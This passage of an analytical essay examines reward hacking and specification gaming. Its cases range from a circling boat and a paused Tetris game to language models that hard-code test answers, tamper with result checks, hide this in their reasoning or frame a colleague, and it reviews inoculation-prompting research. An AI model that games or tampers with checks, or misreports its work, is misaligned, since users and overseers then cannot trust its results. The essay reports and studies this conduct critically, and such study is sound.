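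Dharna and colleagues nevertheless warn against blaming the designer. They say most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions, and they advise against trusting a new objective even after extensive testing. The more common loopholes are, the less poor design explains any particular one, and the less reasonable it is to blame designers for writing an imperfect reward. But designers who know loopholes are common have less excuse for failing to watch what their agents do.

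It can also be unclear which part of the design was at fault. The StarCraft agents ran out of their area of control so that the game's built-in AI would fight for them. Dharna and colleagues explain that they classify this as a case of a flawed environment because the developers fixed the problem by changing the environment. If the developers had penalized the agents instead, the same behaviour would have been classified as a case of flawed rewards, so the label depends on the fix. It would be more accurate to say that the reward and the environment produced the behaviour together, and that changing either could have stopped it.

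Sometimes the agent's ability matters as much as the design. A better player than the Road Runner agent might have moved on to Level 2 under the same reward. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole in a slightly wrong reward, while a poorer one misses it and does roughly what the designer wanted.

### Legitimate optimum

On the third view, the reward is the task. An agent that collects more reward within the rules has done better, even if the designer hoped for something else but did not specify it. Krakovna and colleagues accept this view when the purpose is only to test learning algorithms.

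People who hold this view can also point out that penalizing strange play would have ruled out some brilliant strategies that looked like mistakes. AlphaGo's move 37 is the most famous example, and Dharna and colleagues collected others. Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet about $10,000 into a $100 pot. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, but many have since adopted them. Diplodocus, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, once abandoned its entire homeland and so could no longer build new units. It later fought its way back in and finished in an extremely strong position.

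However, the overbets are admired because they helped to win, which is what the designers wanted. The same kind of search produced both the overbets and the circling boat, which is a good reason not to blame the search, but that doesn't make everything it finds a good solution.

Calling a strategy an "optimum" is also a factual claim, and it is poorly supported in the famous cases. Murphy's program chose the pause from a small set of partly random futures, and OpenAI never showed that circling beat every other strategy. Camping in NetHack earns far less than winning the game, and the airline loophole lowered the model's score. Eurisko's fleets won two tournaments, but that doesn't prove that no other fleet would have done better.

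Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, also note that known examples aren't always optimal under the proxy. They mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that many researchers had trained. In 2021, one group's agent learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator, which showed that the earlier gaits weren't optimal.

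Some of these strategies are optimal, such as stepping back and forth on the eight-cell track, which ties with doing laps. For the Tetris pause, the boat and Eurisko's fleets, the evidence shows at most that the behaviour scored better than the alternatives people or programs had tried. NetHack camping and the airline loophole don't meet even that standard.

### A definition that doesn't need an optimum

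Skalse and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing policies in pairs. They assume that there is a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the agent maximizes. Write J for a policy's expected return. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no change of policy does this, the proxy is *unhackable*.

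Suppose a boat race lasts 100 seconds, each target is worth 10 points, and the designer cares only about finishing.

| Policy | Score (proxy) | Finishes (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Race along the course | 100 | 1 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 150 | 0 |
| Drift at the start | 0 | 0 |

Switching from racing to circling raises the score by 50 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0, so the score is hackable. This holds even if circling isn't the highest-scoring policy. If another policy could score 200 by circling for a while and then finishing, the score would still be hackable, although a good enough agent would finish the race.

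If the designer fills in the lagoon, only racing and drifting are left, and the score and the true reward rank them in the same order. A careful designer can sometimes find a safe proxy like this. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. Rewarding it for only two of the rooms is safe, because the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one. But rewarding it for the attic alone isn't safe, because the proxy then ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

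But almost no proxy is safe when the agent can also act at random. Suppose the lagoon is gone, and the designer now values a fast finish at 10, a slow finish at 8 and drifting at 0. The scores are 100, 50 and 0, so both measures rank the three policies the same way. Now consider a boat that races fast 65 percent of the time and otherwise drifts. Its average score is 65, higher than the slow boat's 50, but its average true value is 6.5, lower than the slow boat's 8.

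The slow race is 50% of the way up the scale of scores but 80% of the way up the scale of true values, and any probability between 0.5 and 0.8 would expose the difference. If the slow race scored 80, it would be at the same point on both scales, and no probability would do so. The proxy is safe only if every policy is at the same point on both scales, which means the proxy must be the true reward in different units.

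This boat has to decide at the start and remember its decision, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose actions using only the current situation. If every such policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Restricting the agent to policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help. But with a finite list of policies, there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable.

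The theorem supports Dharna and colleagues' advice, because nearly every designer who uses a proxy has chosen a hackable one. But it is little help in predicting how often agents will exploit such a proxy. People who worry about proxies are rarely thinking of a boat that tosses a coin and then drifts. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts excellent behaviour that the proxy undervalues, even if an agent would never find it. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which agents trained on deliberately imperfect rewards hacked them in five of nine settings.

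*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking meant to be closer to practice. Designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind, which the paper calls the *base policy*. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that behaviour, so a reward that was never a sensible proxy doesn't count. Hacking occurs if maximizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy does. For CoastRunners, the base policy could be the way people play. They hit targets as they race, so score and progress are probably correlated, and a boat that circles without finishing does worse in the race than they do.

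The two definitions give different results for NetHack. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, while some of the winning entry's characters scored over 30,000 without winning. A policy that reliably won with a low score would therefore earn fewer points than one that reliably scored 30,000 and died, which makes the score hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Under the other definition, if the true reward is winning the game and the base policy is any of the other entries, camping did not reduce the true reward, because no entry came close to winning. Camping was a failure only if the organizers also cared about progress short of a win, which they did.

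Neither definition identifies the true reward. In the toy race, finishing is the true reward only because I listed it that way in the table. If the designer had wanted points, the proxy and the true reward would be identical, so there would be nothing to hack.

### Changing the brief

We can therefore test the three views by keeping the behaviour fixed and changing the designer's stated goal. Suppose OpenAI had said it wanted the highest possible score in CoastRunners, not a win in the race. The boat would still circle the lagoon, catch fire and hit the same three targets, but it would now be doing its task well, even though the agent, its training and its reward were all the same. This counts against the view that the fault lies in the behaviour itself.

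By the same test, if DeepMind had wanted AlphaGo to demonstrate traditional play for beginners, move 37 would have been a failure, however well it worked.

The test is informative only if somebody might sincerely want the new brief, since a brief can be written to excuse any strategy. "Stack the pieces badly and pause just before you lose" would make Murphy's program a perfect Tetris player. The boat passes easily because people do compete for high scores in arcade games. The Tetris program doesn't pass. Pausing satisfies the wording of the most natural alternative, "last as long as possible", but someone who asked for that would probably be just as annoyed to find the game paused.

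Nobody could win the NetHack game, so the competition in effect ranked entries by their median score, and a team that kept its agent near the surface was pursuing what the organizers measured. Lenat's task was to win the tournament, so Eurisko's fleets were a legitimate solution from his point of view. They would have failed the task if he had promised the tournament directors a realistic navy.

When Anthropic reworded the airline policy to state its purpose, it changed the brief too. In that case, the new brief changed the model's behaviour as well as the verdict on whether the model was gaming the task.

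A strategy that would be legitimate under a different objective can still involve behavior that wouldn't be. The ChatGPT models that used a browser as a calculator also behaved as though they had searched the web. Even if their developers had wanted as many browser calls as possible, this would still have misled the user.

### The five cases together

| Case | Did it miss the intended task? | Did the objective or rules lead to it? | Was it the best available under the objective? |
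|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing Tetris | Yes | Probably, since clocks looked like progress | Not shown |
| Circling boat | Yes, if the task was to race | Yes, the score ignored progress round the course | Not shown, but it beat racing normally |
| NetHack camping | Yes for the organizers, less clearly for the teams | Yes, but some teams chose it deliberately | No, winning scores far more |
| Airline ticket | Yes for the airline, no for the customer | Partly, since clearer wording stopped it | No, it lowered the test score |
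| Eurisko's fleets | No for Lenat, yes for the directors | Yes, the rules allowed it | Not shown, but it won twice |

The columns correspond to the gaming, design and optimum views, and the answers in a row don't have to agree. Gaming is about how a strategy relates to somebody's intention, design is about its cause, and optimum is about how it relates to the stated objective. The boat missed the intended task because its reward was poorly chosen, and it may also have been doing the best thing possible under that reward.

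These are different claims and need different evidence. Checking whether the boat's behaviour was optimal requires knowing the reward, the discount factor and the layout of the course. Testing whether the reward caused the behaviour requires changing the reward and retraining the agent. Finding out whether it was gaming requires asking OpenAI what it wanted. People often argue as though proving one of these claims settled the others.

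Anthropic has taken all three views of the airline ticket case. It praised the solution as legitimate in its announcement but criticized it in the system card for missing the spirit of the policy. In the system card, it also advised businesses to write policies precisely enough to close loopholes, especially if they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi asked whom the model was supposed to be aligned *to*, and reported that other companies' models disagreed with its choice when asked.

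The views do conflict when people have to decide what to do next. Someone who calls a strategy legitimate may mean that nothing should change, while someone who calls it gaming may want to correct the agent and leave the reward alone. For the boat, I think the design view gives the most useful advice, because OpenAI could change the reward or the course, and blaming the boat would achieve nothing. That view is less complete for the NetHack teams, because although the organizers chose the measure, the teams knew what the game was about and decided to exploit the measure.

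### When the system understands

A language model can be more like those teams than like the boat. If it can work out what the user wants but exploits the wording anyway, it is "gaming" the task in the ordinary sense, and ignorance of the goal no longer excuses it.

A model's understanding of its task also weakens the claim that such a strategy correctly solves the problem as posed. The boat's problem consisted only of a score, whereas a language model's problem includes the user's request and whatever purpose a competent reader would find in it. A solution that defeats that purpose is therefore wrong on the problem's own terms, unless the instructions conflict, as the airline's and the customer's did. The designer still has some responsibility, perhaps more than before, since a sentence about the purpose is much easier to write than a perfect reward.

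Telling models explicitly not to exploit particular features of a task may not be enough. In experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, this instruction made models do it much less often but didn't stop it. If misunderstanding were the only cause, the instruction should have stopped it. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In each pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent. Part of this increase may be due to greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything.

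Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found much the same during training. They rewarded four coding models for passing tests that the models could tamper with. Telling the models not to tamper delayed and reduced the tampering but didn't prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised it. One model could still identify the methods as hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

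It is difficult to tell from a model's explanations what it understood. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, deals with this by auditing actions. The audit counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, for instance by editing the program that collects the results. Reasoning can support the finding but is never required, because models differ widely in how much of it they reveal. The audit records ambiguous specification gaming separately. Most in-rules strategies would presumably belong in that category, since a boat circling for points uses only ordinary steering commands.

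### Permission to hack

Since 2025, researchers have also studied how changing the instructions during training affects what a model learns. The usual fix for a faulty reward is to make it fit the task better, but in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed the instructions to match the behaviour that training would encourage. They trained a small model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer, and added a request for such programs to each prompt. When tested without the request, the model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the difference between the training and test prompts alone doesn't explain the result.

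Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with an instruction saying that it always speaks Spanish. Tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They think the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

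MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learn to hack coding tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced this in tests that included a scenario where a model could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. When the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but they misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to hack.

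Teaching a model in advance that hacking is a useful way to find flaws didn't reduce its misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking this way. One began with OpenAI's circling boat, then described how the industry had learned to value such exploits. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, but after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its lowest misbehaviour score in four training runs was slightly above their highest in five.

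Permission in the prompt doesn't always help either. According to Jose and Stastny, it had no measurable benefit in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a replication at the UK AI Security Institute. But there was little misbehaviour to prevent in that study, and a commenter on Golechha and colleagues' post noted that this and the wide error bars make the result hard to interpret.

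The improvement can also depend on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models hacked nearly every time with the prompt used in training and almost never without it. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still bring out broad misbehaviour in models trained this way. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such behaviour until something in the context triggers it.

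Wichers and colleagues kept the programs the same and changed only the request, so whether an action defeats the request can affect what a language model learns from it, and is not just a label that people add afterwards. But the hacks in these experiments were hard-coding answers, ending tests early or tampering with checks, which do not obey the rules. A closer test would be to reward a model for padding its maths solutions, tell it in half of the training runs that the aim is to collect points for steps, and then see how it writes when asked only for the answer.
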